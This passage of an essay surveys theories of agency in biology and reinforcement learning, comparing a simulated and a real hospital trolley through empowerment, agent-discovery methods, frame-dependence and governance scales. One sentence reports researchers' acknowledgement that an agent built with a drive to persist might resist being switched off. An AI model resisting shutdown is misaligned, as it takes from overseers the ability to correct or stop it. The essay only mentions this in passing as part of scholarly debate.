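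The last part of Jaeger's argument uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between "small" and "large" worlds. In a small world, such as the two-state corridor, every problem has a defined starting state, target and set of possible steps between them. In a large world, most problems are not defined in this way, and an organism has to work out what is relevant before it can solve anything. Jaeger thinks that no algorithm can do this in general, because to search for the relevant features it would already need to know which features to search among. Even a bacterium overcomes this difficulty, because it has evolved ways to tell nutrients from toxins and needs the nutrients to survive, whereas an algorithm, he writes, "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

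Jaeger overstates the contrast when he says that nothing in an algorithm's world is hidden from it. A poker program has no access to its opponent's cards, and the trolley can't detect what is around a corner. He could reply that the trolley's world contains only code and data, so whatever lies around the corner is not part of it. But by that standard a bacterium's world would contain only what its receptors register, which sounds quite small. Barandiaran and colleagues describe the world of *E. coli* as a succession of rising and falling intensities, without even a notion of its own movement through space. The bacterium still differs from the trolley because it made its receptors itself and may die if their signals are wrong. The argument from large worlds therefore rests on the argument from self-production and adds little to it.

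Jaeger also infers that artificial general intelligence is not a realistic prospect. This forecast is separate from the definition of agency as requiring self-production, since a machine might deal well with ambiguous problems without making any of its own parts. Later machines could refute the forecast but not the definition.

Biologists disagree about the underlying idea too. Jaeger holds that the behaviour of organisms cannot be reduced to physics and chemistry. DiFrisco and Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". They object to proponents who claim that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball answers that they have chosen a broad target, but agrees that such bold claims would need strong proof.

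### Where goals come from

Jaeger's account leaves open how a self-producing system could first arise. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, reach this problem by asking where rewards come from. An engineer writes the reward for an artificial system, while an animal's reward may reflect how far its temperature, energy and so on are from the levels it needs. Evolution set those levels, but it can only work on things that already survive and replicate, so it can't explain how the first such thing came to have something at stake.

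Hamidi and Deacon look for the answer in thermodynamics. A living thing has to stay away from equilibrium, the state into which matter settles when no energy flows through it. A candle flame is also away from equilibrium, but it ends itself by burning up the wax that sustains it. They favour a theory called autogenesis, in which two processes that would each stop if left alone keep each other going. In one, molecules speed up each other's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container. If the first process produces the material for the container, the container forms around the reacting molecules and stops them from drifting apart. When the container breaks, the reactions start again and rebuild it. Such a unit can succeed or fail at persisting by a standard that nobody outside it has set.

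Evolution also gives them a reason to doubt that a single reward can express every goal. Suppose an animal can forage, which brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, or rest, which brings no food and no risk. It wants as much food as possible while keeping the risk at or below 1%. Always foraging is too dangerous, so the best policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin, which gives 5 units on average at a risk of 1%. Now replace the goal with one reward for foraging and another for resting. If one reward is higher, the animal should always choose that action. If the rewards are equal, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, including those that break the limit. No choice of rewards makes the coin toss the only best policy. This counts against Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis as a general account of goals, but it doesn't show that agency needs a living body, because a program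 can obey a risk limit without being alive.

Hamidi and Deacon admit that they haven't shown how autogenesis could give rise to an evolutionary process in a brain. They also admit that a thermodynamic notion of agency is not enough to explain human agency, though they think it is necessary. Their chain of questions leads to a plausible answer about where norms first came from, but they would need a further argument to show that a system with borrowed norms can't act on them.

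### Building mortality into a learner

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, also think that having something to lose matters, but they want to give machines something to lose. They keep the reinforcement-learning loop but treat the agent as part of the environment, as it is in the physical world, so the environment can alter the agent's sensors, policy and motors.

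Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent sensitive to a state of the environment if that state changes its sensors, policy or motors, as when a collision bends a trolley's wheel. On this definition, ordinary simulated learners already have what they call "a formal level of embodiment", since rewards from the environment change their policies. But the environment cannot change most of such an agent. For example, no event in an Atari game can blur DQN's view of the screen or take away one of its buttons.

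An agent is mortal if it can enter a terminal state, which none of its actions can get it out of. Unlike the end of an ordinary episode, this state is not followed by a reset. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that changes to its own parts make such a state more likely. A change is more irreversible the more time and energy it takes to undo. Smashing a glass jar is much harder to undo than taking off its lid, and for the agent, a terminal state is impossible to undo.

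Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent should keep its options open, and they measure options by empowerment. This is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future states:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action and S′ the later state. I(A; S′) is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach.

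On an open floor, a trolley that can move to any of four neighbouring cells has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a fault makes "left" and "right" lead to the same cell, the trolley can reach only three cells and its empowerment drops to about 1.58 bits. With two moves instead of one, a working trolley can end up in nine different cells, which gives about 3.17 bits. At the bottom of a stairwell, where every action leaves it in the same place, its empowerment is 0. Empowerment is also 0 if the floor is so slippery that every action sends the trolley to one of the four cells at random, because the choice of action doesn't affect which cell it reaches.

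An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid stairwells even without a penalty for falling. Work on a related principle, under which agents maximise the variety of their future actions and states, gives some support to this idea. Christov-Moore and colleagues report that these agents go straight to food when their energy is low and otherwise behave in varied, exploratory ways, although they get no explicit reward for survival.

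Hamidi and Deacon object that schemes such as empowerment maximisation replace one human-designed objective with another. This seems right about the programs, since somebody has to write the instruction to maximise empowerment and could just as easily write one to minimise it. A trolley programmed to maximise empowerment would also have no reason to deliver anything, because it has more options at a crossroads than at the end of a ward.

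Christov-Moore and colleagues also hope that vulnerable agents will come to care for others, because partners who are doing well can expand what an agent can do. One result they cite suggests that shared vulnerability is not enough. Two agents each had to keep their internal state within limits to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's condition didn't help. It helped only when its partner's condition affected its own drive. The researchers acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist being switched off, but they suspect that powerful agents with no stake in the world would be more dangerous.

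### Is simulated death enough?

A simulation can contain loss that nothing inside it can reverse. Christov-Moore and colleagues list ways to make simulated agents more vulnerable, such as adding noise to worn sensors, weakening motors as damage builds up, and draining a store of energy with every action. A programmer could go further and have the computer delete the policy, with no backup, when the energy reaches zero. By their definition this agent would be mortal, and it would still be mortal if engineers kept a backup, because the definition depends on whether the agent itself can get out of the terminal state.

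Jaeger would not consider this enough, because an algorithm can be stored, erased and reloaded without harm and spends no energy on keeping itself going. The point about storage is weak, since laboratories keep bacteria in freezers for years and thaw them alive, and nobody concludes that bacteria have nothing at stake. The point about energy is better, because the simulated energy store has no connection with the electricity that runs the program, and nothing the agent does keeps the processor going. If the programmer removed the line that deletes the policy, the processor would go on running with the store empty. A bacterium without food stops because its chemistry stops, and nobody could prevent that by removing a rule.

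This difference does not quite match the one between simulated and physical systems, because a programmer could simulate only a set of chemical rules and let a pattern form that lasts as long as its own activity rebuilds it. If that activity failed, the pattern would fall apart without any instruction to delete it. Jaeger grants that algorithms can emulate self-production, and he cites the self-producing patterns in cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. He denies that the result would be alive or a true agent, partly because he thinks an algorithmic simulation of an organism must be incomplete, and partly because the pattern would still exist only in software.

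Barandiaran and colleagues have less reason to exclude it, because their definition refers to processes that sustain one another, not to molecules. They also say that an ideal definition would let someone determine whether a system in a simulation is operating as an agent, even if the simulation's variables were unlabelled. A self-maintaining pattern in simulated chemistry might count as an agent under such a definition. DQN would not, since nothing it does in a game helps sustain the network that plays it.

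### Robots, pilots and hospitals

On Jaeger's view, moving a policy from a simulator into a warehouse robot does not create an agent, because the robot does not maintain itself. The robot can fall off a loading dock and never work again, which could not happen in the simulator, but things that don't maintain themselves, such as vases, can also break. The robot doesn't make its motors or repair its wheels, and if it is switched off for a month it will still be the same robot.

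Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot is a harder case, because it goes back to recharge. Its computing needs a charged battery, and the battery stays charged only because the computing steers the robot to the charger. Neither process could continue without the other, which is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues require. They would probably still exclude the robot, arguing that a separate controller following a fixed norm acts on the system from outside. That may not be a fair reason to exclude it, because reflexes in animals can work in much the same way, and they leave the status of reflexes open.

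The reverse case is a pilot training in a flight simulator. Her surroundings are simulated and a crash costs her nothing, but she is as much an agent as she was at breakfast. The line that Jaeger draws therefore runs between living and non-living things, and it crosses the line between real and simulated environments:

| System | Environment | Agent if agents must be alive? | Agent if agents need only maintain themselves? |
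| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Physical | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot in a flight simulator | Simulated | Yes | Yes |
| Trained policy in a simulated warehouse | Simulated | No | No |
| The same policy in a warehouse robot | Physical | No | No |
| Robot that recharges itself | Physical | No | Doubtful |
| Self-maintaining pattern in simulated chemistry | Simulated | No | Possibly |

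The looser standard could also count things much larger than a robot as agents. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions of 2009 do not mention being alive, and argues that this kind of account can show that some groups, and some combinations of people and machines, are autonomous agents. A hospital could be such an agent. Its technicians charge and repair the trolleys, the trolleys carry supplies to the wards, and the wards' work brings in the money that pays the technicians. The trolley would then be part of an agent but not an agent itself.

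McGann's *Situated Agency* (2014), a response to the same three conditions, ties agency closely to the situations in which people act. He asks whether, given that tie, agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only a term that people apply to them. If it is only a term, there may be no fact beyond people's usage that settles whether the agent in the corridor is the trolley or the hospital.

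## The view that agency depends on how the observer describes the system

If agency depends partly on how an observer describes a system, there may be no single answer to whether the agent in the corridor is the trolley or the hospital. This idea goes back to Daniel Dennett, who held that people can explain the same thing from different "stances". From the physical stance, an observer predicts the trolley's turn from voltages, motors and friction. From the design stance, the observer relies on what engineers built the trolley to do, which is to take the action with the highest number. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the trolley as if it were rational, assumes that it wants to reach the ward and believes the ward is to the right, and predicts that it will turn right.

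Dennett holds that it makes sense to call something an agent when the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well and other explanations would be less useful. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are more useful. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it's cold, turn on the heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". A game-playing computer is a clear case of an agent. AlphaGo's policy network can play go well without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is far shorter. The same reasoning applies whether the board is physical or simulated.

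### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best available action towards it. The observer lists possible devices and possible goals, gives each a starting weight, and works out how probable the observed moves are under each. Let M_d be the weighted average for the devices and M_g the weighted average for the agents. If the observer starts out undecided between the two, then

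P(agent | observed moves) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here is a simplified example, which is not one of theirs. A trolley in a narrow corridor can try to move north, south, east or west. Its only sensor shows whether the next cell to the east is clear. A device picks one move for "clear" and one for "blocked", so there are 4 × 4 = 16 devices. An agent wants to reach one of eight places by the shortest route, and only one of those places, the ward, lies to the east. All the devices have equal weight, and so do the goals. Whether the trolley is a device or an agent, it makes the predicted move 94% of the time and each of the other three moves 2% of the time.

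Suppose the trolley goes straight to the ward in five moves. Four of the 16 devices predict this, so M_d is about 4/16 × 0.94⁵ = 0.18. Only one of the eight goals predicts it, so M_g is about 1/8 × 0.94⁵ = 0.09. The probability that the trolley is an agent is one in three, so a device is a better explanation than a goal.

Now suppose someone leaves a bed in the corridor, and the trolley goes round it through a side passage, moving two east, one north, two east, one south and one east. The sensor reads "blocked" at the bed, where the trolley turns north, and again at the end of the passage, where it turns south. None of the 16 devices predicts both turns, so M_d falls to about 0.0018. The goal of reaching the ward predicts all seven moves, so M_g is 1/8 × 0.94⁷ = 0.081. The probability that the trolley is an agent rises to 98%.

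A device that follows a fixed list of seven moves could also fit the detour, but there are 4⁷ = 16,384 such lists, so each would start with a tiny weight, whereas the goal of reaching the ward starts with 1/8. A better alternative is a device with sensors on every side and the rule "go east if possible, otherwise turn to whichever side is open", which is quite simple and fits the detour perfectly. To tell this device from an agent, the observer would need another obstacle, such as a dead end that the device would enter and a trolley heading for the ward would avoid.

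Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted to what was in front of the triangle and to its last move, and each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path of the triangle | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better description |
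| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going as fast as possible to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The random path shows a limitation of the method. Neither description predicts the path well, but the formula divides all the probability between the two and assigns 92% to the device description.

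On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back to reach a different one. If the observer assumed that agents sometimes change their goals, the agent description scored 30.3 and the device description 64.5, where lower is better. If the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, the agent description scored 92.1, and the device description was better. An observer's assumptions about agents in general can therefore change which description scores better for the same path.

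The experimenter could steer the triangle along any path, and steering it in circles would produce the behaviour of a device, so the result describes the path and not what produced it. For the same reason, Butlin's two trolleys, one trained by reward and the other on a list of the first one's choices, would get identical scores. This is an advantage for predicting what the trolleys will do, but the scores leave out the difference between them that mattered to Butlin.

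### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) see two problems with judging a system by how it happens to behave. If the system makes only one choice between two options, an observer has too little evidence to tell whether it is pursuing a goal, because "it turns right" is as short as any description that mentions a goal. A system can also produce a good result by accident. For example, a rock may be the right size to block a pipe and stop the water, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

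They therefore propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on ice choosing between two squares. It ends up in the square it chooses 75% of the time and slips into the other 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

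The same method can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely to appear wherever the mouse ends up, and then makes the ice more slippery. The mouse now has no reason to change its choice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system under several assumptions. One is that every agent always acts optimally, which real learners often don't.

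In the two-state corridor, the matching intervention is to swap the destinations, so that "left" now leads to the ward and "right" to the cupboard. A fully trained Q-learning trolley starts with a value of 9 for "right" and 1 for "left". With a learning rate of 0.5, three trips to the cupboard lower the value of "right" to 5, then 3, then 2. If the trolley then tries "left" at random, it reaches state 2, where the last step already has a value of 10. The value of "left" rises to 5, halfway from 1 to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The trolley now prefers "left", so it passes the test.

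If engineers had frozen the policy before the swap, the trolley would have kept going to the cupboard. Kenton and colleagues accept this result. They count the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different corridor, but in general they do not count the trained policy as one. Likewise, a thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so they count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

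| System | How well does a goal predict its behaviour? (Orseau and colleagues) | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stone | Badly | No |
| Thermostat | About as well as a simple rule | No, but its designers would |
| Frozen go-playing network | Very well | Not in general, but its training process would |
| Trolley that is still learning | It depends on the path | Yes |

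Butlin, by contrast, still counts a frozen trolley as an agent because its learning explains what it does. Both sides agree on what the frozen trolley will do but disagree about whether calling something an agent should depend on what produced its behaviour or on what would change it. Kenton and colleagues are mainly concerned with safety, for which the ability to change matters a great deal.

Their "in general" allows for exceptions. A network can have fixed weights and still use a memory of recent events. If such a network went to the cupboard twice, remembered this and turned left on the third trip, the trained policy itself would have adapted. The same is true if a language model reads that a command now deletes files instead of copying them and then chooses a different command. For such systems, an observer has to test the policy and the training separately.

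A commenter on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and that a system combined with the process that made it is a strange sort of object. Describing the agent in the hospital as a training run that ended last year has a practical use, though it does sound odd, because someone has to retrain the trolley if it keeps visiting an empty room.

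### Four choices before a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise from such disagreements. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' proposed conditions for agency into four, and argue that checking each one requires a prior choice. Together, the four choices make up a "reference frame".

One choice the observer makes is where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, who may or may not count the stick as part of what they sense and act with. In reinforcement learning, this choice can affect which policy is best. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) describes a program that plays Atari games and shrinks each screen image before its network processes it. The shrinking can count as part of the agent or the environment,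 and the program runs identically either way.

Jiang gives another example of how the best policy can change. In a simplified version, a game ends in one of two rooms, A or B, each with two doors. The left door wins in room A and the right door wins in room B. The player's earlier moves can raise the chance of ending in room A from 50% to as much as 100%. The game sends a signal that identifies the room, but a filter removes the signal before it reaches the player's network.

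If the filter belongs to the agent, the environment supplies the signal. The optimal policy is then to use the signal to pick the correct door, which always wins, so the earlier moves don't matter. If the filter belongs to the environment, the signal never reaches the agent, and the optimal policy is to make room A as likely as possible and always choose the left door. A learner behind the filter would gain nothing from copying an expert who could see the signal, because the expert had no reason to make good moves early in the game.

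The observer also chooses which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint, the thermometer that a factory builds from it, and the accuracy of the thermometer's readings. If an analysis includes all three, their method identifies the blueprint as the decision and accurate readings as the goal. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision. If only accuracy is left out, the blueprint is the decision and the goal is to produce a thermometer of a certain kind. All three analyses are reasonable. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes.

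The observer also needs a way to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C has the goal of setting it to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematics alone doesn't exclude such goals. If every outcome has zero reward, every action is optimal, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour therefore add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

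The remaining choice is which changes count as adapting. The frozen trolley adapts in the sense that it does one thing at the junction and another in state 2, but not in the sense of changing what it does in the same situation. This is much the same disagreement as the one over whether a frozen policy is an agent.

Reinforcement learning gives little guidance on these choices. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. Q-learning doesn't fill this gap because it is only one method an agent might use. They also criticise treating learning as a search that ends once it finds a solution, and want researchers to study agents that keep adapting. If adapting is what makes something an agent, a system trained in the usual way stops being an agent when its policy is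 frozen after training.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 argument for frame-dependence is philosophical. They leave it to later work to define reference frames mathematically and prove that agency depends on them. Their examples show that observers can disagree about each condition for agency, but not that every system has two equally good frames that lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is an agent.

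### What a measurement of goals can show

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with MacDermott and colleagues' (2024) measure of how well the pursuit of a given goal predicts a system's choices. Suppose a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. The measure gives the mouse a score of zero, as it would for any other behaviour in that maze, so a low score may be due to the environment rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

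They also ask how specific a goal should be. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by offering cream cheese or a yellow block. But each answer raises a finer question, such as whether the mouse would want the cheese tomorrow. The same problem arises with the trolley that learned to stop half a metre from the ward door, because its behaviour in training fitted both "reach the door" and "get within half a metre of the door".

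Calculating a score becomes much harder when several agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each mouse should do depends on the other's strategy, and the amount of calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The usual way to avoid this is to treat the other mouse as part of a fixed environment, which ignores how the mice respond to each other.

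Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking inside a network reveals its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another program to work out from a network's weights which task it had learned, and the program did no better than guessing. This fits their view that different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal, but it is weak evidence about agents. The networks just sorted points into classes, so they had goals only in a very thin sense. The program also used only the raw weights, and a better method might have succeeded. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of program may explain the result.

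They conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system and doesn't reveal a goal inside it. They don't reject such scores, but they want researchers to state their assumptions and use the scores only where those assumptions are reasonable. This is sound advice, but it doesn't support the slogan in their title, because observers can check and agree on how well a model fits a system. Two people who use the same list of goals and the same record of a mouse's movements will get the same score.

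### Some frames predict better than others

Agency can depend on a frame without the choice of frame being arbitrary. The speed of a train depends on whether an observer measures it from the platform or from another train, but it is not a matter of taste. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, so their comparison with reference frames is so far only an analogy.

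In one respect, though, frames for agency are easier to choose between than frames in physics, because some predict much better than others. The hypothesis that the trolley wants to reach the ward predicts that it will take a detour if a bed blocks the corridor, while the hypothesis that a rock wants to be a rock predicts only what was already obvious. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that observers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If that principle works, the choice is not arbitrary in the ordinary sense.

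A poor frame can also lead to a false conclusion. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in which one part of a program, the critic, estimates rewards, and another part, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. Their method identifies two agents, while a coarser but also accurate analysis of the whole program identifies one. But if an analyst treats only the critic as an agent and the actor as a mere mechanism, a standard analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its environment or its reward. So there may be no fact about whether the program is one agent or two, but it is wrong to describe the critic as the only agent.

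Some quantities don't depend on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. Jiang shows that one of them is the average reward a given policy earns from the start of an episode. Many learning algorithms also behave the same wherever the boundary is. Two observers will therefore see the same game and the same score, even if only one of them counts the Atari program's image-shrinking as part of the agent.

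Observers who compare descriptions by predictive power can still disagree, because the usefulness of a prediction depends on what the observer wants to know and can calculate. Someone who could compute the path of every electron in the trolley would not need to mention the ward. Orseau and colleagues allow for this by letting an observer's starting weights reflect background knowledge and limited computing power. Two hypotheses can also make the same predictions in every situation tested so far, as "reach the door" and "get within half a metre" did in training.

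But most people who disagree about the trolley's agency could agree on the answers to specific questions, such as whether it will find another route if a bed blocks the corridor, or change direction without retraining if the ward moves. The answers don't depend on the frame once the observers have agreed what to change and what to record. The remaining disagreement would be about which answers a system must give to be called an "agent".

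Defenders of the view that agents must maintain themselves could object, correctly, that a bacterium's membrane exists whether or not anyone notices it. But the observer still has to decide that the membrane is the boundary that matters for agency, even if there are good reasons to choose it. Drawing the boundary there lets the observer predict what the bacterium will take in, push out and swim towards.

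### Why these tests are easier in a simulator

Testing whether a system would adapt requires comparing its behaviour in changed and unchanged environments. In a simulated corridor, engineers can swap the ward and the cupboard by editing a line of code, and run each version thousands of times from the same starting point. In a hospital, they would have to move the ward and wait for the trolley to make enough trips, while the staff, the patients and the condition of the floor also changed. Kenton and colleagues expect automatic discovery of agents to be most practical where experiments take few resources, such as in software simulations.

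The commenter on the summary of *Discovering Agents* thinks this exposes a weakness in the method. A programmer can specify and control everything that determines what happens in a simulation. In the real world, observers often can't change the mechanism behind an event and have to guess at it from the events themselves, so the mechanism in their model may be imaginary. An observer of a real hospital may therefore be unable to apply the definition, though this doesn't make the definition wrong.

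Exact resets have a similar advantage. Jiang notes that some estimates require an experimenter to return to the same state and see what happens next, which is probably possible only in a simulation. The result also depends on how engineers do the reset. If they copy the computer's entire memory, they also copy the state of its random-number generator, so a trolley that takes the same action will slip in the same place every time. If they instead replay the trolley's observations and actions up to that point, the next slip is still random. They need repeats in which the slips differ to learn how the trolley copes with a wet floor.

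Observers are also more likely to agree on a frame in a simulator than in a real hospital, because the simulator's program already defines the variables, the reward and the boundary between agent and environment. Their agreement about the simulated trolley may therefore depend as much on the programmer's choices as on the trolley itself.

For these reasons, it is easier to establish agency in a simulation than in the physical world, but this does not mean that simulated systems have more of it. If a hospital trolley kept learning by the same method, it could also change direction after the ward moved, whether or not anyone had set up an experiment to check.

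## The view that what matters is what the actions change

People who write rules for AI systems often need to know what a system can do to others before anyone intervenes. Much of the work on governance therefore treats agency as a matter of degree that depends in large part on the power to change things people care about. On this view, the hospital trolley has more agency than the simulated one, even when both run the same policy.

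### Four characteristics

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, do not try to say where agency begins. They list four characteristics and hold that a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal that people set without instructions on how to reach it.
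- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types queries, opens the papers, follows their bibliographies and takes notes. A more agentic system can do all of this given only the topic. The user then no longer has to choose the relevant papers, and may not be able to choose them.

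Chan and colleagues compare this to delegation. A hospital, for example, doesn't tell a porter where to put each foot. In principal-agent theory, from economics, a principal delegates tasks to an agent whose incentives and information differ from the principal's own. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" partly to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. A trained trolley can do things nobody intended even if its code has no bugs.

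Of the four characteristics, only directness of impact separates the two trolleys. The simulated trolley changes little outside the computer until an engineer reads the results and acts on them, whereas the hospital trolley passes a patient before anyone has checked its decision. An agent can also act directly without motors, as the program that buys paper from a shop does. The smart glasses act only through their wearer.

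They make the puzzling claim that many factory robots are autonomous but have no agency, because the robots stay within the factory and affect only the intended product. But a welding robot acts on the world very directly. And if having only intended effects removes agency, a trolley that knocks over drip stands has more agency than one that delivers without knocking anything over. Underspecification is a better reason to rank the robot low, since engineers have usually specified its movements in advance.

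### A scale of efficacy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn similar ideas into numbered levels. They rate a system on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, without requiring it to have mental states like a person's. Efficacy, which is also one of Dung's dimensions, combines how much the system controls outcomes in its environment with how much that environment matters to human life and well-being.

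They distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output, make decisions or act. In a physical environment, the system handles tangible objects directly, and nobody can simply reset the results.

| Environment | Observation only | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
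| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

AlphaGo gets E.1, because it can affect only the outcome of games and cannot change the rules. The 2022 chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2, because it can influence what people think and decide but cannot act online. A Waymo self-driving car gets E.4, because it changes the flow of traffic directly and other road users bear the consequences.

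The scale leaves out some programs that act directly on the real world. To show why efficacy matters, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The first belongs in the mediated row, but the second fits no row, because its market is not simulated, no human stands between it and the trade, and it touches no tangible object. They meet the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could operate a browser. They rate it E.3 because it works mainly in a mediated environment but can also act more directly through software.

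Their own starting point suggests a way to fix this. Before they name the three kinds of environment, they say that environments differ in whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and what the changes mean for others. A trade in a live market would have lasting effects that are hard to reverse and matter to others, so a row for live digital systems would be closer to the physical row than to the simulated one.

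The paper presents the levels as rough guides that may need different weights for different uses. That caution is sensible, because the matrix ranks a program with complete control of a simulation equally with a machine that has slight control over physical things, and a regulator with one inspector would surely not treat the two cases as equal.

A definition can also depend on the setting without depending on what the system's actions change. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) define agentic AI as software that takes multiple steps within a company's business processes. They accept that this excludes an autonomous robot that collects unknown creatures from the deep sea. Their definition may help a firm choose software, but it is little help to someone concerned about the robot's effects on the seabed.

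### Scoring the two trolleys

Neither scheme includes the corridor as an example, but their definitions give fairly clear scores. The simulated and real trolleys run the same frozen policy, and the hospital lets the real trolley travel without a porter.

| Scheme | Characteristic | Simulated trolley | Hospital trolley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification | Some: engineers set a reward, not a route | The same |
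| | Directness of impact | None outside the program | High |
| | Goal-directedness | High | The same |
| | Long-term planning | Slight: two linked steps | The same |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy | A.1, a single automated task | The same |
| | Efficacy | E.1 | E.3 |
| | Goal complexity | GC.1, one goal pursued directly | The same |
| | Generality | G.1, one task | The same |

The trolleys differ in one row of each scheme. If engineers connected the simulated trolley's outputs to real motors and sensors, its efficacy would rise from E.1 to E.3 without any change to its policy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept this, noting that one underlying model's profile may vary hugely with its tools and surroundings, and they ask when one agent becomes a different agent. The trolley would most naturally count as the same agent with more power, just as a porter given the keys to the pharmacy is still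 the same porter.

The level of control is harder to determine than the table suggests. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose empowerment as one possible measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Control is constrained if the score is above 0 and below 0.33, and comprehensive if it is 0.67 or higher. At the junction, the trolley's two actions lead to two different places, so the choice between them carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information about where it will be, the maximum for two actions. If the scale measures a share of that maximum, the trolley scores 1 and its control is comprehensive. That gives it E.3 in the simulation and E.5 in the hospital, the level of a system that runs critical infrastructure.

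The score is misleading, probably because the calculation includes only the trolley's own position. If the calculation also includes the lifts, beds, staff and patients, the trolley controls very little of what happens. To get a sensible score, an analyst first has to decide what belongs in the environment, which is one of the choices that Abel and colleagues say an observer must make.

Empowerment is also the same at the simulated junction and the real one. The difference in efficacy comes entirely from the choice of row, which depends on a judgement about what people care about.

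### Does a virtual action change anything real?

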